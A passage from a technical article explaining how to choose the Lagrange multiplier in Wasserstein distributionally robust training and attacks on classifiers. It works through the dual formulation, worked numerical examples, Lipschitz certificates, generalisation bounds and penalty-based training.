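# Choosing the Lagrange multiplier in Wasserstein distributionally robust training and attacks

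## Wasserstein balls, adversarial attacks and the dual problem

Wasserstein distributionally robust training chooses a machine-learning model's weights to minimise the largest average error over all distributions within a set Wasserstein distance of the training sample. Ordinary training minimises the average error on the sample alone. The Wasserstein distance measures how far data points must move to turn one distribution into another. Robust training of this kind therefore suits threats that alter inputs slightly, such as an attacker who edits the pixels of an image until a classifier mislabels it.

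The idea belongs to distributionally robust optimisation, a field with roots in operations research, statistics and control theory. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace it to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a newsvendor should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. The field combines two older approaches. Stochastic programming minimises an expected loss and assumes the probability distribution is known. Robust optimisation uses no probabilities and minimises the loss under the worst outcome in a set, which can make its decisions too cautious. Distributionally robust optimisation minimises the worst expected loss over a set of distributions, called the ambiguity set. Early ambiguity sets fixed moments such as the mean and variance, but very different distributions can share those moments, so later work turned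 to sets of all distributions within some radius of the data.

Such a set contains infinitely many distributions, too many to search directly. A duality theorem replaces this search with one over a single non-negative number, the Lagrange multiplier λ, which acts as a penalty per unit of perturbation. When training or attacking a network in this framework, one can fix λ in advance, solve for the value that matches a chosen radius, or eliminate it with a gradient-based approximation.

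### Losses, perturbations and transport

Let x be an image, a vector of n pixel values between 0 and 1, and let y be its correct label. The loss J(x, y) increases as the classifier's output on x gets further from y. Neural networks commonly use the cross-entropy loss, minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. J also depends on the network's weights w. P is the distribution of the observed data, usually with mass 1/N on each of N labelled images.

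An attacker replaces x by a perturbed image x', and a norm ‖x' − x‖ measures the size of the change. The l_2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length; the l_∞ norm is the largest change in any one pixel. Every norm has a dual norm,

‖g‖_∗ = sup { ⟨g, u⟩ : ‖u‖ ≤ 1 },

the largest inner product that g can have with a vector of length at most one. Its use here comes from gradients. If g is the gradient of the loss at x, then a perturbation of norm at most δ can raise the loss, to first order, by at most δ‖g‖_∗. The l_2 norm is its own dual, and the attacker's best small step runs along the gradient. The dual of l_∞ is l_1, the sum of absolute values, and the best step changes every pixel by δ in the direction of the sign of its gradient.

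Comparing whole distributions takes one more notion. A coupling π of P and Q is a joint distribution of pairs in which the first member follows P and the second follows Q. One can read it as a transport plan: it specifies how much mass moves from each point of P to each point of Q. For labelled images, let the distance d between (x, y) and (x', y') be ‖x − x'‖ if the labels agree and infinity if they differ. The p-Wasserstein distance is then

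W_p(P, Q) = inf over couplings π of ( E_π[d^p] )^(1/p), for 1 ≤ p < ∞.

The Wasserstein distance of order p = 1 is the average distance moved under the optimal transport plan. For p = 2 it is the root mean square distance, and for p = ∞ it is the largest distance that the plan moves any mass, ignoring a set of probability zero. Changing a label has infinite cost, so a plan that turns any share of the cats into images labelled "dog" exceeds every finite budget.

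The Kullback–Leibler divergence, the best-known alternative to the Wasserstein distance, compares the probabilities that two distributions give to the same value and ignores how close different values are to each other. Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, illustrate the consequence with three versions of one photograph: a low-contrast copy that serves as the observed data, the true picture, and a version too dark to show much detail. Computed on histograms of grey levels, the divergence from the observed copy is 2.33 for the dark version and 5.05 for the true picture, so any Kullback–Leibler ball around the observed copy that contains the true picture also contains the dark version. The 1-Wasserstein distance reverses the order, with 30.7 for the true picture and 84.0 for the dark one. A more basic objection for adversarial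 attacks is that a Kullback–Leibler ball around a finite sample contains only reweighted versions of that sample, and therefore no perturbed images.

### Pointwise and distributional attackers

The Wasserstein ball of radius δ around P is the set of all Q with W_p(P, Q) ≤ δ. Robust training solves

minimise over w: V(δ) = sup { E_Q[J(x, y)] : W_p(P, Q) ≤ δ }.

The worst-case loss V(δ) is the highest expected loss an adversary can cause within the ball. The order p determines the kind of adversary.

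At p = ∞ the constraint applies to each image separately. A distribution Q lies in the ball when some plan moves no mass further than δ, so the adversary can treat each image alone and look for the worst x' within distance δ of it. The worst-case loss becomes

V(δ) = E_P[ sup { J(x', y) : ‖x' − x‖ ≤ δ } ],

which is the objective of standard adversarial training, as Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, point out. Attacks of this kind are pointwise attacks. Zhang, Yang and Gao (2022), in *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, prove the identity for continuous transport costs on complete, separable metric spaces. They also construct a discontinuous cost for which it fails. No multiplier appears in this formula, so the choice of λ is a question about finite p only.

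With finite p, the ball limits an average of the perturbation sizes, so in a distributional attack the adversary may leave some images unchanged and perturb others more. In an invented example with δ = 0.3, four correctly classified images are at distances 0.1, 0.3, 0.8 and 2 from the nearest misclassified input, counting the decision boundary as misclassified.

- At p = ∞ every image may move by 0.3. The first two cross the boundary and the error rate is 50%.
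- At p = 1 the average move may be 0.3, which makes a total of 1.2 over the four images. Moving the first three costs 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.2, and the error rate is 75%.
- At p = 2 the average squared move may be 0.09, a total of 0.36. The first two images use 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. The third would cost 0.64 and only 0.26 remains, so the adversary moves about 41% of its mass across. The error rate is 60.2%.

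The adversary can move a fraction of an image because it chooses a distribution, which can put part of the image's mass in one place and part in another. Gao and Kleywegt describe the same greedy rule for attacks on a probability, which first moves the points that use the least budget and splits the last one when the budget runs out.

The ordering of the three results follows from the definition of the Wasserstein distance. For any fixed transport plan π, (E_π[d^p])^(1/p) is non-decreasing in p by Jensen's inequality, and minimizing over plans preserves the order. Hence W_1 ≤ W_p ≤ W_∞, so balls of the same radius δ are nested, with the p = 1 ball outermost and the p = ∞ ball innermost. An adversary of finite order can therefore produce any distribution that a pointwise adversary with the same radius can.

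The nesting of the Wasserstein balls shows only that the distributional threat is at least as strong as the pointwise one, although Bai and colleagues call it strictly stronger. The two are equally strong if the loss is linear in x with the same gradient g everywhere and pixel limits do not bind. The worst-case rise in loss is then δ‖g‖_∗ for every order, because dividing the perturbation budget unevenly across images gains nothing. The advantage of a finite order comes from images differing in their gradients or in their distance from the decision boundary.

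How much this should worry a practitioner is debatable. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certificates and Wasserstein Distributional Attacks for Deep Neural Networks*, argue that common benchmarks significantly overestimate robustness, because they test only pointwise attacks while many theoretical guarantees refer to the larger p = 1 ball. They are right to object to comparing an attack on one set with a guarantee on another, but whether the benchmarks overstate or understate the danger in practice depends on the attacker. In the example above, the p = 1 adversary moves the third image by 0.8, more than twice the radius. If a person would notice any change larger than 0.3, they would notice this one. Finite p makes more sense when the attacker's total effort is limited, or when Q represents a shift in the data that no attacker caused.

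### From distributions to a single number

The dual problem follows from the definition of V(δ) in four steps. Write r = δ^p for the cost budget. Raising both sides of the constraint to the power p gives

V(δ) = sup { E_Q[J] : W_p(P, Q)^p ≤ r }.

Next, move the constraint into the objective with a multiplier λ ≥ 0. Consider, for a given Q,

inf over λ ≥ 0 of { E_Q[J] + λ( r − W_p(P, Q)^p ) }.

If Q is within the budget, the bracket after λ is non-negative, so the expression reaches its minimum at λ = 0, where it equals E_Q[J]. If Q exceeds the budget, the bracket is negative, and raising λ drives the expression to minus infinity, so such a Q cannot attain the supremum. The constrained problem therefore equals the supremum over all Q of the infimum over λ.

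The third step swaps the two operations. Taking the infimum over λ outside and the supremum over Q inside can only raise the value, because the adversary now picks Q after λ is on the table:

V(δ) ≤ inf over λ ≥ 0 of { λr + sup over Q of ( E_Q[J] − λ W_p(P, Q)^p ) }.

The last step simplifies the inner supremum. W_p(P, Q)^p is the cost of the cheapest plan from P to Q, and it enters with a minus sign, so the adversary may as well maximise over plans and destinations together:

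sup over plans π that start from P of E_π[ J(x', y) − λ d^p ].

Nothing now ties the move of one image to the move of another. The budget that they used to share has become a price that each pays alone. For every x the adversary can pick the x' that gives the best balance of damage against cost, and the expression becomes the average over P of

φ_λ(x) = sup over x' of { J(x', y) − λ‖x' − x‖^p }.

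Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, call this function the robust surrogate, and their penalty method trains on it with λ fixed. It is never smaller than the ordinary loss, because x' = x is always allowed and has zero transport cost. The label y stays the same because changing it has infinite transport cost. At λ = 0, this requires the convention that zero times infinity equals infinity, which Zhang and colleagues adopt.

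Under conditions that the sections below spell out, the inequality is an equality:

V(δ) = inf over λ ≥ 0 of { λδ^p + E_P[φ_λ(x)] }.

For N training images, the expectation is an average of N separate maximisations. Blanchet and Murthy (2016) stress in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport* that the only distribution on the right-hand side is P, which we already have and can sample from.

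### Every multiplier gives an upper bound

The "≤" half of the result, weak duality, needs neither the best λ nor any condition beyond expectations that make sense. Blanchet and Murthy prove it in a few lines. Take any λ ≥ 0 and any plan π whose average cost is within r. By the definition of the supremum, φ_λ(x) is at least J(x', y) − λd^p for every pair that the plan produces. Averaging and adding λr gives

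λr + E_P[φ_λ(x)] ≥ E_π[J(x', y)] + λ( r − E_π[d^p] ) ≥ E_π[J(x', y)].

The final inequality holds because π satisfies the budget constraint. Since π was arbitrary, the left-hand side is an upper bound on the expected loss that the adversary can achieve within the budget.

The same four images can illustrate the bound, with p = 2 and a loss of 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. Moving an image at distance D from the error region raises the penalized loss only if λD² is below 1, so the surrogate is max(1 − λD², 0). The bound is 0.45 + (0.95 + 0.55)/4, or 82.5%, at λ = 5 and 65.5% at λ = 1. It is lowest at λ = 1/0.64 ≈ 1.56, where it equals the true worst case of 60.2%.

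A well-known guarantee is a special case of this bound. Take p = 1 and suppose that the loss is L-Lipschitz in x, so that moving x changes the loss by at most L times the distance moved. If λ = L, no perturbation raises the loss by more than its penalty, so φ_L(x) equals the ordinary loss and V(δ) ≤ E_P[J] + Lδ. Le and colleagues show that this bound can be loose, using a loss on the real line with slope 1 near zero and slope 1/2 beyond |x| = 1, and a single data point at x = 2. The Lipschitz constant is 1, so the guarantee bounds the rise in loss by δ, but the worst-case rise is only δ/2. Setting λ = 1/2 in the dual gives this exact value, whereas λ = 1 gives the looser bound.

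An upper bound of this kind depends on accurate values of the surrogate φ_λ. For a neural network, the inner maximisation may have many local maxima. A search that stops at one below the global maximum underestimates φ_λ, and the computed bound may then lie below the true worst case.

### When the bound is exact

Strong duality, the full equality, does not require the loss to be concave in the input x, so it can hold for neural networks, whose losses are far from concave. The expected loss and the average cost are both linear in the transport plan, and linear problems of this type usually have no gap between the original problem and its dual. Strong duality still requires some technical conditions, which successive papers have weakened.

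Blanchet and Murthy require the loss to be upper semicontinuous, so that it takes the higher value at a jump, and to have a finite average under P. The transport cost must be lower semicontinuous and zero only when a point does not move. The data may lie in any complete, separable metric space, including spaces of random paths, and P may be any probability distribution on that space.

Gao and Kleywegt use costs of the form d^p and require that, far from the data, the loss grow no faster than a constant times d^p. If it grows faster, moving a tiny mass far enough can make the expected loss arbitrarily large under any positive transport budget, and both sides of the duality are infinite. This cannot happen when pixel values are restricted to between 0 and 1, because the distance mass can move is bounded. Gao and Kleywegt's constructive proof starts from the condition for a minimum over λ and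 builds distributions within the ball whose expected loss approaches the dual value.

The proof by Zhang and colleagues is shorter and covers more cases. They treat the worst-case loss as a function of the transport-cost budget r. This function never falls as r grows, and it is concave because if one distribution is feasible for a small budget and another for a large one, an equal mixture of the two is feasible for the average budget and its expected loss is the average of theirs. The Legendre transform of this concave curve gives, for each slope λ, the intercept of the line with that slope that touches the curve from above. Here the intercept equals the value of the penalised problem with multiplier λ. Applying the transform again recovers the curve as a minimum over λ. The optimal λ is therefore a slope of the curve at r, so it never rises as the budget grows.

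That argument assumes that the adversary can maximise at each data point separately. Zhang and colleagues call this the interchangeability principle and prove that the dual formula holds for all positive budgets if and only if the principle holds for every positive λ. The principle holds for finite datasets and for complete, separable metric spaces. Their theorem also covers fixed labels directly because it permits infinite costs, whereas Blanchet and Murthy assume finite ones.

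Equality can still fail when the budget is zero. If P has all its mass at 0, and the loss is 0 there and 1 everywhere else, then the worst-case loss with no budget is 0. The dual formula gives 1, because any positive budget is enough to move the mass off 0. This can't happen if the loss is continuous and satisfies the growth condition. For an image classifier with a continuous loss, the dual is therefore exact, and the hard part is computing φ_λ.

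### How the adversary spends the budget

Blanchet and Murthy give two conditions that link the optimal λ to the worst-case distribution, when one exists. First, if the adversary moves mass from x to x', then x' attains the supremum in φ_λ(x). Second, λ times the unused part of the budget r equals zero (complementary slackness). If λ is positive, the adversary therefore uses the whole budget, and the average transport cost is exactly r. If λ is zero, perturbations are not penalized, and the budget is enough to move every data point to an input where the loss is at its maximum.

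We can therefore test a proposed multiplier λ by finding the best x' for each image and averaging the transport costs. If the average exceeds r, λ is too low. If the average is below r and λ is positive, λ is generally too high. Ties for the best x' complicate the test. In the four-image example with p = 2, the adversary does equally well at the optimal λ by moving the third image or leaving it in place. The average cost is 0.185 if the image moves and 0.025 if it stays, while the budget is 0.09, so the adversary must split the image's probability between the two positions to use exactly the whole budget. Gao and Kleywegt prove that whenever a worst-case distribution exists, there is one that splits at most one of the N data points between two destinations and sends each of the others to a single destination.

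Some problems have no worst-case distribution. Gao and Kleywegt give an example on the half-line with p = 1, all data at zero, and a loss that is zero up to some point a > 0 and then rises with slope 1. If a share ε of the mass moves to distance δ/ε, the expected loss approaches δ as ε shrinks to zero, but no distribution in the ball reaches δ. Such cases can't occur when pixels are bounded and the loss is continuous.

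### Radius or average cost

Some papers use "budget" for a limit on the Wasserstein distance, the radius δ, while others use it for a limit on the average transport cost, r = δ^p. The two limits are often written with the same letter, but they are equal only when p = 1 or the radius is 0 or 1.

| Work | Symbol for the limit | What it limits | Equal to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | δ | distance | δ |
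| Gao and Kleywegt | θ | distance | δ |
| Le and colleagues | ε | distance | δ |
| Blanchet and Murthy | δ | average cost | r = δ^p, if the cost is d^p |
| Sinha and colleagues | ρ | average cost | r = δ², for a squared distance |
| Zhang and colleagues | ρ | average cost in the main theorem, distance in the p-Wasserstein form | r or δ |

Raising the radius to the power p gives the budget for the average cost, and taking the p-th root of the budget gives the radius. With p = 2, a radius of 0.5 corresponds to a budget of 0.25, so entering 0.25 as the radius makes the ball half as wide as intended. Sinha and colleagues write γ for the multiplier. The p in their usual cost, ‖z − z₀‖_p², denotes the norm rather than the order of the Wasserstein distance, which is 2 here. The multiplier is the same in both conventions as long as the cost is d^p, because it multiplies r in both. If an implementation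 instead uses half the squared distance as its cost, the same ball has a budget of δ²/2 and a multiplier twice as large.

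## What the multiplier measures and how it changes with the budget

The optimal multiplier λ is the rate at which the worst-case loss grows with the budget for average transport cost. If λ = 3, increasing the budget by 0.01 raises the worst-case loss by about 0.03. Economists call such a rate a shadow price. The optimal λ depends on the classifier, the data and the budget, so a value that is right for one budget can be badly wrong for another.

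### The multiplier as a slope

Write v(r) for the worst-case loss at cost budget r, so that V(δ) = v(δ^p), and G(λ) for the average surrogate E_P[φ_λ(x)]. The dual formula becomes

v(r) = min over λ ≥ 0 of { λr + G(λ) }.

For a fixed λ, the expression in brackets is a straight line in r with slope λ. At each budget, v(r) is the height of the lowest of these lines. A minimum of straight lines is concave, so v is concave, which agrees with the mixture argument in the previous section. Zhang and colleagues also prove that at every positive budget some λ attains the minimum, because G(λ) never falls below the ordinary average loss while λr grows without limit as λ does.

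Suppose that λ_r is optimal at budget r. At any other budget s it still gives a valid upper bound, so

v(s) ≤ λ_r s + G(λ_r) = v(r) + λ_r (s − r).

The line on the right touches the curve at r and never passes below it, so λ_r equals the derivative of v at r wherever that derivative exists.

The same inequality shows that the multiplier never rises with the budget. If budgets r < s have optimal multipliers λ_r and λ_s, then v(s) ≤ v(r) + λ_r(s − r) and v(r) ≤ v(s) − λ_s(s − r). Adding the two gives 0 ≤ (λ_r − λ_s)(s − r), so λ_s ≤ λ_r. The adversary uses its best opportunities first, so each further unit of budget adds no more damage than the one before.

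The result also holds when we minimise over the weights w instead of fixing them. The trained worst-case loss is then a minimum of concave curves, which is concave, so its slope also falls as the budget grows. This assumes that training finds the best weights at every budget. With neural networks it may not, so a network trained at a larger radius may have a larger multiplier than one trained at a smaller radius.

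### Kinks and straight stretches

A concave curve can have corners, where it has no single slope, and straight stretches, where the slope is constant over a range of budgets. The curve for the four-image example from the previous section, with p = 2, has both. Moving a whole image at distance D uses D²/4 of the budget and adds 1/4 to the error rate, so the slope while the adversary moves that image is 1/D².

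| Cost budget r | Radius δ | Distance of the image being moved | Optimal λ | Error rate at the end of the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.0025 | 0 to 0.05 | 0.1 | 100 | 25% |
| 0.0025 to 0.025 | 0.05 to 0.158 | 0.3 | 11.1 | 50% |
| 0.025 to 0.185 | 0.158 to 0.430 | 0.8 | 1.56 | 75% |
| 0.185 to 1.185 | 0.430 to 1.089 | 2 | 0.25 | 100% |
| above 1.185 | above 1.089 | none | 0 | 100% |

Within each range, every budget has the same λ, so fixing λ does not determine the exact radius. For example, λ = 1.56 is consistent with any radius between 0.158 and 0.430.

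At a corner, a range of multipliers is optimal for the same budget. For r = 0.025, the dual bound is 0.025λ + (2 − 0.1λ)/4 = 50% for every λ between 1.56 and 11.1. A solver may return any λ in this range, and the bound will still be exact.

Continuous losses can produce the same behaviour. A straight stretch appears when some image has two equally good perturbations at different distances. A corner appears when the best perturbations do not change as λ varies, for instance because every pixel that affects the loss has already reached 0 or 1.

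### A worked example with squared loss

Take two data points on the real line, 0.2 and 1.4, with equal mass, the loss x² and order p = 2. The ordinary average loss is (0.04 + 1.96)/2 = 1. For each x the adversary maximises

x'² − λ(x' − x)².

If λ ≤ 1, the penalty cannot keep up with the loss and the supremum is infinite. If λ > 1, setting the derivative to zero gives a best displacement of x' − x = x/(λ − 1), and the surrogate is φ_λ(x) = λx²/(λ − 1). Since x² averages 1, the dual problem is

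minimise over λ > 1: λδ² + λ/(λ − 1).

The derivative is δ² − 1/(λ − 1)², which is zero at λ = 1 + 1/δ. Substituting this value gives V(δ) = (1 + δ)².

| Radius δ | Cost budget r | Optimal λ | V | Shift of 0.2 | Shift of 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 11 | 1.21 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 3 | 2.25 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0.2 | 1.4 |

At δ = 0.5, the two points end up at 0.3 and 2.1. The larger point moves seven times as far as the smaller one because the loss is steeper there. Moving either point slightly further raises its loss at the rate 2x' and its transport cost at the rate 2(x' − x). The ratio of these rates is 0.3/0.1 = 3 for the smaller point and 2.1/0.7 = 3 for the larger one, and this shared ratio is the multiplier. If the ratios differed, the adversary could increase the total loss by shifting budget from the point with the lower ratio to the point with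 the higher one.

The example also shows why it matters which quantity sits on the horizontal axis. As a function of the cost budget, the worst-case loss is 1 + 2√r + r, which is concave, and its slope 1 + 1/√r falls. As a function of the radius it is (1 + δ)², which is convex, and its slope 2(1 + δ) rises. The chain rule links the two slopes:

dV/dδ = pδ^(p−1) λ.

At δ = 0, the slope in the radius is 2. This is the gradient sensitivity Υ, which a later section uses to estimate λ from gradients. The slope in the cost budget is infinite at the same point, so λ grows without limit as the radius shrinks. As the radius grows, λ approaches 1 rather than zero, because the loss grows as fast as the squared distance.

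Using a multiplier at the wrong radius loosens the dual bound. With λ = 11 at δ = 0.5, the bound is 11 × 0.25 + 11/10 = 3.85, while the true worst case is 2.25. With λ = 3 at δ = 0.1, the bound is 3 × 0.01 + 3/2 = 1.53, while the true worst case is 1.21. Both are valid upper bounds, but they exceed the true worst case by 71% and 26%, respectively.

The perturbations for λ = 11 are too small for δ = 0.5. They reach a radius of only 0.1 and a loss of 1.21, so an attack that uses them misses almost half of the worst-case loss. The perturbations for λ = 3 are too large for δ = 0.1, because they reach a radius of 0.5 and use 25 times the allowed budget. An evaluation that reports the loss on perturbed data without checking how far the data moved can therefore make a classifier look more or less robust than it is.

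### Units of the multiplier

Because λ is a loss divided by a transport cost, its value depends on the units of both. If we store pixels on a scale from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, distances grow by a factor of 255 and squared distances by 65,025. For p = 2, the multiplier for the same attack is therefore 65,025 times smaller. A value of λ from one implementation can't be reused in another unless the scaling, the norm and the order p all match.

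Doubling the loss doubles λ, but switching to a different loss can also change how classifiers rank by worst-case loss. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) proves that this ranking matches the ranking by worst-case error rate for all datasets, positive radii and classifiers only if the loss is a positive multiple of the error indicator plus a constant for each label. In that case, λ for the loss is λ for the error rate multiplied by the same positive factor. Cross-entropy does not have this form. A low λ for cross-entropy means that its worst-case value is growing slowly with the budget, but the worst-case error rate may be growing quickly at the same budget.

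### Upper limits on the multiplier

If the loss never exceeds some maximum M, the optimal λ has a simple upper limit. The worst-case loss is at most M, and the surrogate is at least the ordinary loss, so

M ≥ v(r) = λr + G(λ) ≥ λr + E_P[J].

Rearranging gives

λ ≤ (M − E_P[J]) / r.

This limits the search for λ to a finite interval. If a classifier's loss is capped at 10 and averages 0.5, the optimal λ is at most 9.5/0.25 = 38 at δ = 0.5 and p = 2. The limit can be well above the optimal λ. In the four-image example at r = 0.09, the limit is 11.1 and the optimal λ is 1.56. But no better formula exists that uses only M, the mean and r, because the largest optimal λ sometimes equals the limit. This happens when every image lies at the same distance D from the error region and r = D², where both are 1/D².

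The multiplier is also bounded when the loss is Lipschitz, even if the loss itself is unbounded. If the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance, the worst-case rise is at most Lδ for every order p, because the ball of order p lies inside the ball of order 1. The inequality above then gives λδ^p ≤ Lδ, or λ ≤ L/δ^(p−1).

*Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models* (Le and Malick, 2024) proves a similar limit for a problem with entropic regularisation. The regularisation penalises the adversary for departing from a reference plan that scatters each point at random, for example with Gaussian noise. Let m be the highest average transport cost of this scattering over all starting points, and let F bound the absolute loss. For budgets r > m, the search for the multiplier can stop at 2F/(r − m). The numerator is at least M − E_P[J], and the denominator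 is the budget minus the most that the scattering can use on average.

### Order 1 and Lipschitz certificates

When p = 1, the transport cost is the distance itself, and a Lipschitz constant L can be used as the multiplier for every budget. Setting λ = L gives the bound from the previous section, V(δ) ≤ E_P[J] + Lδ, known as a Lipschitz certificate. The same bound holds when p = 2, but the multiplier that produces it is L/(2δ), which changes with the radius δ.

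The certificate is exact only if the optimal λ equals L. In the counterexample of Le and colleagues described earlier, L is 1 but the optimal λ is 1/2 at every budget. If the data point is at 0 instead of 2, the adversary can move mass toward the bend at x = 1, and the loss rises by 1 per unit of distance up to the bend. So until r = 1, the optimal λ is 1 and the certificate is exact. After that, all the mass has reached the bend, moving it further raises the loss by only 1/2 per unit, and the optimal λ drops to 1/2. The same loss function can therefore have a tight or a loose certificate, depending on the data and the budget.

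The slope far from the data gives a lower limit on λ. Suppose that inputs can take any real values, and let κ be the highest rate at which the loss can keep growing per unit of distance as the input moves off to infinity. If λ < κ, the adversary can make the penalised loss as large as it likes by sending a point far enough, and the dual bound is infinite. The optimal multiplier must therefore lie between κ and L, and

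E_P[J] + κδ ≤ V(δ) ≤ E_P[J] + Lδ.

In the bent example κ is 1/2 and L is 1, and the optimal λ attains both.

In *Tight Robustness Certificates*, Le and colleagues derive bounds of this type for neural networks. A ReLU network, whose hidden units output the larger of 0 and their input, divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided cells. Within each cell, the network's score for each label is an affine function of the input. Let a_k be the gradient of the score for label k in a given cell. For an image with correct label y, the slope of the cross-entropy loss in that cell is at most the largest dual norm ‖a_k − a_y‖_∗ over the wrong labels k. The maximum of this bound over all cells and over the labels present in the data serves as L.

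The lower bound depends only on directions in a cell's recession cone, which are those in which one can travel forever without leaving the cell. Along such a direction u, with ‖u‖ = 1, the loss eventually grows at the rate of the largest ⟨a_k − a_y, u⟩, and κ is the largest such rate over all cells and directions. The two bounds are equal if the steepest score difference belongs to an unbounded cell and the direction in which it increases fastest lies in that cell's recession cone. If the steepest cell is bounded, the adversary can exploit its slope only over a limited distance, and the certificate may be loose.

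Logistic regression has a single cell, so its certificate is always exact. Take one data point at x = 0 with loss log(1 + e^x) and δ = 0.5. The loss at 0 is 0.693 and the certificate is 1.193. The adversary can nearly reach the certificate by moving 1% of the mass to x = 50, which gives 0.99 × 0.693 + 0.01 × 50 = 1.186. A pointwise attacker with the same radius reaches only log(1 + e^0.5) = 0.974. The exactness of a certificate at p = 1 can therefore depend on a tiny share of very distant inputs. If pixels must stay between 0 and 1, the adversary can't use those inputs. The upper bound still holds, but the argument for the lower bound no longer works.

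For smooth networks, the upper bound uses the largest dual norm of the loss gradient over all inputs. Le and colleagues also give a lower bound that grows in proportion to δ, but it also assumes that the loss keeps growing far from the data. This assumption fails for a network on the real line with scores 0 and tanh x, where the correct label has score 0. Its loss log(1 + e^(tanh x)) stays below log(1 + e) ≈ 1.31, so no lower bound that grows in proportion to δ can hold. Here κ is zero, and the optimal λ shrinks towards zero as the budget grows.

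### Why p = ∞ has no single price

Images share a multiplier only if they share a budget. At p = ∞ each image has its own limit, ‖x' − x‖ ≤ δ, and cannot use what another leaves unspent, so each constraint has its own multiplier. With the squared loss and δ = 0.5, a pointwise adversary moves 0.2 to 0.7 and 1.4 to 1.9. Increasing δ slightly would raise the loss at a rate of 1.4 for the first point and 3.8 for the second. Unlike a pointwise adversary, an adversary of order 2 would shift budget to the second point until a little more budget raised the loss equally at both.

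One could still charge a price for the largest shift in the whole dataset. Zhang and colleagues derive the penalised problem that results:

sup over ρ ≥ 0 of { E_P[ sup over ‖x' − x‖ ≤ ρ of J(x', y) ] − λρ }.

The adversary must choose ρ for all images together, so the problem no longer splits into one maximisation per image as it does for finite p. The worst-case loss at p = ∞ need not be concave, or even continuous, in the radius. In the four-image example, it stays at 50% from δ = 0.3 until just below δ = 0.8, then jumps to 75%. At δ = 0.5, the best bound from any multiplier on the largest shift is 60%, because each bound is linear in δ and so cannot fall below the smallest concave curve that lies above the steps.

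Taking the limit of large finite p does not give a usable multiplier for p = ∞ either. For a linear loss with gradient g, the worst-case loss is E_P[J] + δ‖g‖_∗ at every order p, and the optimal multiplier is ‖g‖_∗/(pδ^(p−1)). At δ = 0.5, the multiplier is ‖g‖_∗ for p = 2, about 51‖g‖_∗ for p = 10 and about 10^13‖g‖_∗ for p = 50. For radii above 1, it instead tends to zero as p grows.

### Keeping the multiplier away from zero

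Let r_c be the smallest cost budget at which the optimal λ can be zero, because every data point can reach the maximum loss. In the four-image example it is 1.185, the average squared distance to the error region. For smaller budgets, concavity gives a lower limit on λ:

λ ≥ (M − v(r)) / (r_c − r).

At r = 0.09 this limit is 0.36, and the true value is 1.56.

Training compares many losses, one for each setting of the weights, so it needs a lower limit on λ that holds for all of them. Le and Malick define the critical radius as the smallest r_c over the whole family of losses, measured on the true data distribution. In their notation, a radius limits the average transport cost. They assume that the critical radius is positive, which excludes a classifier with zero loss everywhere. They prove that there is a λ_low > 0 such that, for every loss in the family and every budget up to a quarter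 of the critical radius, the dual minimum is attained at some λ of at least 2λ_low. The proof uses the lowest average cost among the optimal perturbations at each λ. As λ falls to zero, the smallest such cost in the family approaches the critical radius. For small enough λ, the adversary would therefore exceed any such budget, so the optimal multiplier must be higher.

Le and Malick use this limit to prove that robust training generalises. They want the worst-case loss around the n training samples to be at least the ordinary expected loss on the true distribution. The direct route is to choose a ball so large that it contains the true distribution, but the number of samples this requires grows exponentially with the dimension of the data. Comparing the two dual problems avoids this. Let P_n be the sample, P the true distribution, and gap the difference E_P[φ_λ] − E_{P_n}[φ_λ]. Then

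λr + E_{P_n}[φ_λ] = λ( r − gap/λ ) + E_P[φ_λ].

Sampling error therefore acts as if it reduced the budget by gap/λ. If λ could approach zero, this reduction might use up any budget. With λ at least λ_low, the reduction is at most α/√n with high probability, for a constant α. Any budget above α/√n then stays positive after the reduction, and the robust loss on the sample is at least the expected loss on the true distribution. This holds for all losses in the family at once, provided n is large enough.

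Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick proved a guarantee of the same form in 2023. According to Le and Malick, that result relies on a squared norm as the transport cost, a Gaussian reference distribution, growth conditions, and compactness assumptions that implicitly impose strong requirements on where the loss is highest. Their own theorem allows general continuous costs and losses, including ReLU networks and max-pooling. It requires the data to lie in a compact set and the family of losses to be compact and not too complex.

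The guarantee is only as useful as the value of λ_low, because α contains a term 96/λ_low². For deep networks the theorem shows that a positive λ_low exists but does not supply a number. For logistic regression Le and Malick obtain

λ_low ≥ ω / ( 8(1 + e^(DΩ)) ),

where ω and Ω are the smallest and largest norms allowed for the weight vector and D is the diameter of a ball that contains the data. With ω = 1 and DΩ = 10, the right-hand side is about 1/176,000 and the term in α is about 3 × 10^12. Unless a sharper estimate of λ_low is available, the theorem then asks for more samples than any real dataset contains. The 1/√n rate is informative about how the radius should shrink as data accumulate, but the constants are too large to set a radius in practice.

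## Training with a fixed multiplier

Robust training has to choose both the weights w and the multiplier λ, and the simplest approach is to choose λ once and leave it alone. The term λr in the dual formula then no longer depends on the weights, so it drops out, and training minimises the average surrogate

G(w, λ) = E_P[φ_λ(x)]

over w alone. Sinha and colleagues developed this method for neural networks. They explicitly give up on reaching a radius set in advance. In return, if λ is large enough and the loss is smooth, finding the worst perturbation of an image becomes an easy optimisation problem.

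### The training loop

Each training step does three things:

1. Draw a training image x with label y.
2. Starting from x' = x, run gradient ascent on J(x', y) − λ‖x' − x‖². The experiments use 15 ascent steps.
3. Move the weights a small step against the gradient of the ordinary loss at the perturbed image, w ← w − α∇_w J(x', y).

The weight update ignores the dependence of the best x' on w. This is legitimate because the penalised loss is flat in x' at its maximum, so a slight shift of x' has no first-order effect on φ_λ. This holds only if the maximum is unique and the ascent gets close to it.

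Standard adversarial training uses the same loop except in the second step, where it runs gradient ascent on the loss alone and pulls x' back whenever it leaves a ball of fixed radius around x. Training with a penalty has no such ball, so an image moves until a further step would increase the penalty by more than it increases the loss.

### Why a large multiplier makes the search easy

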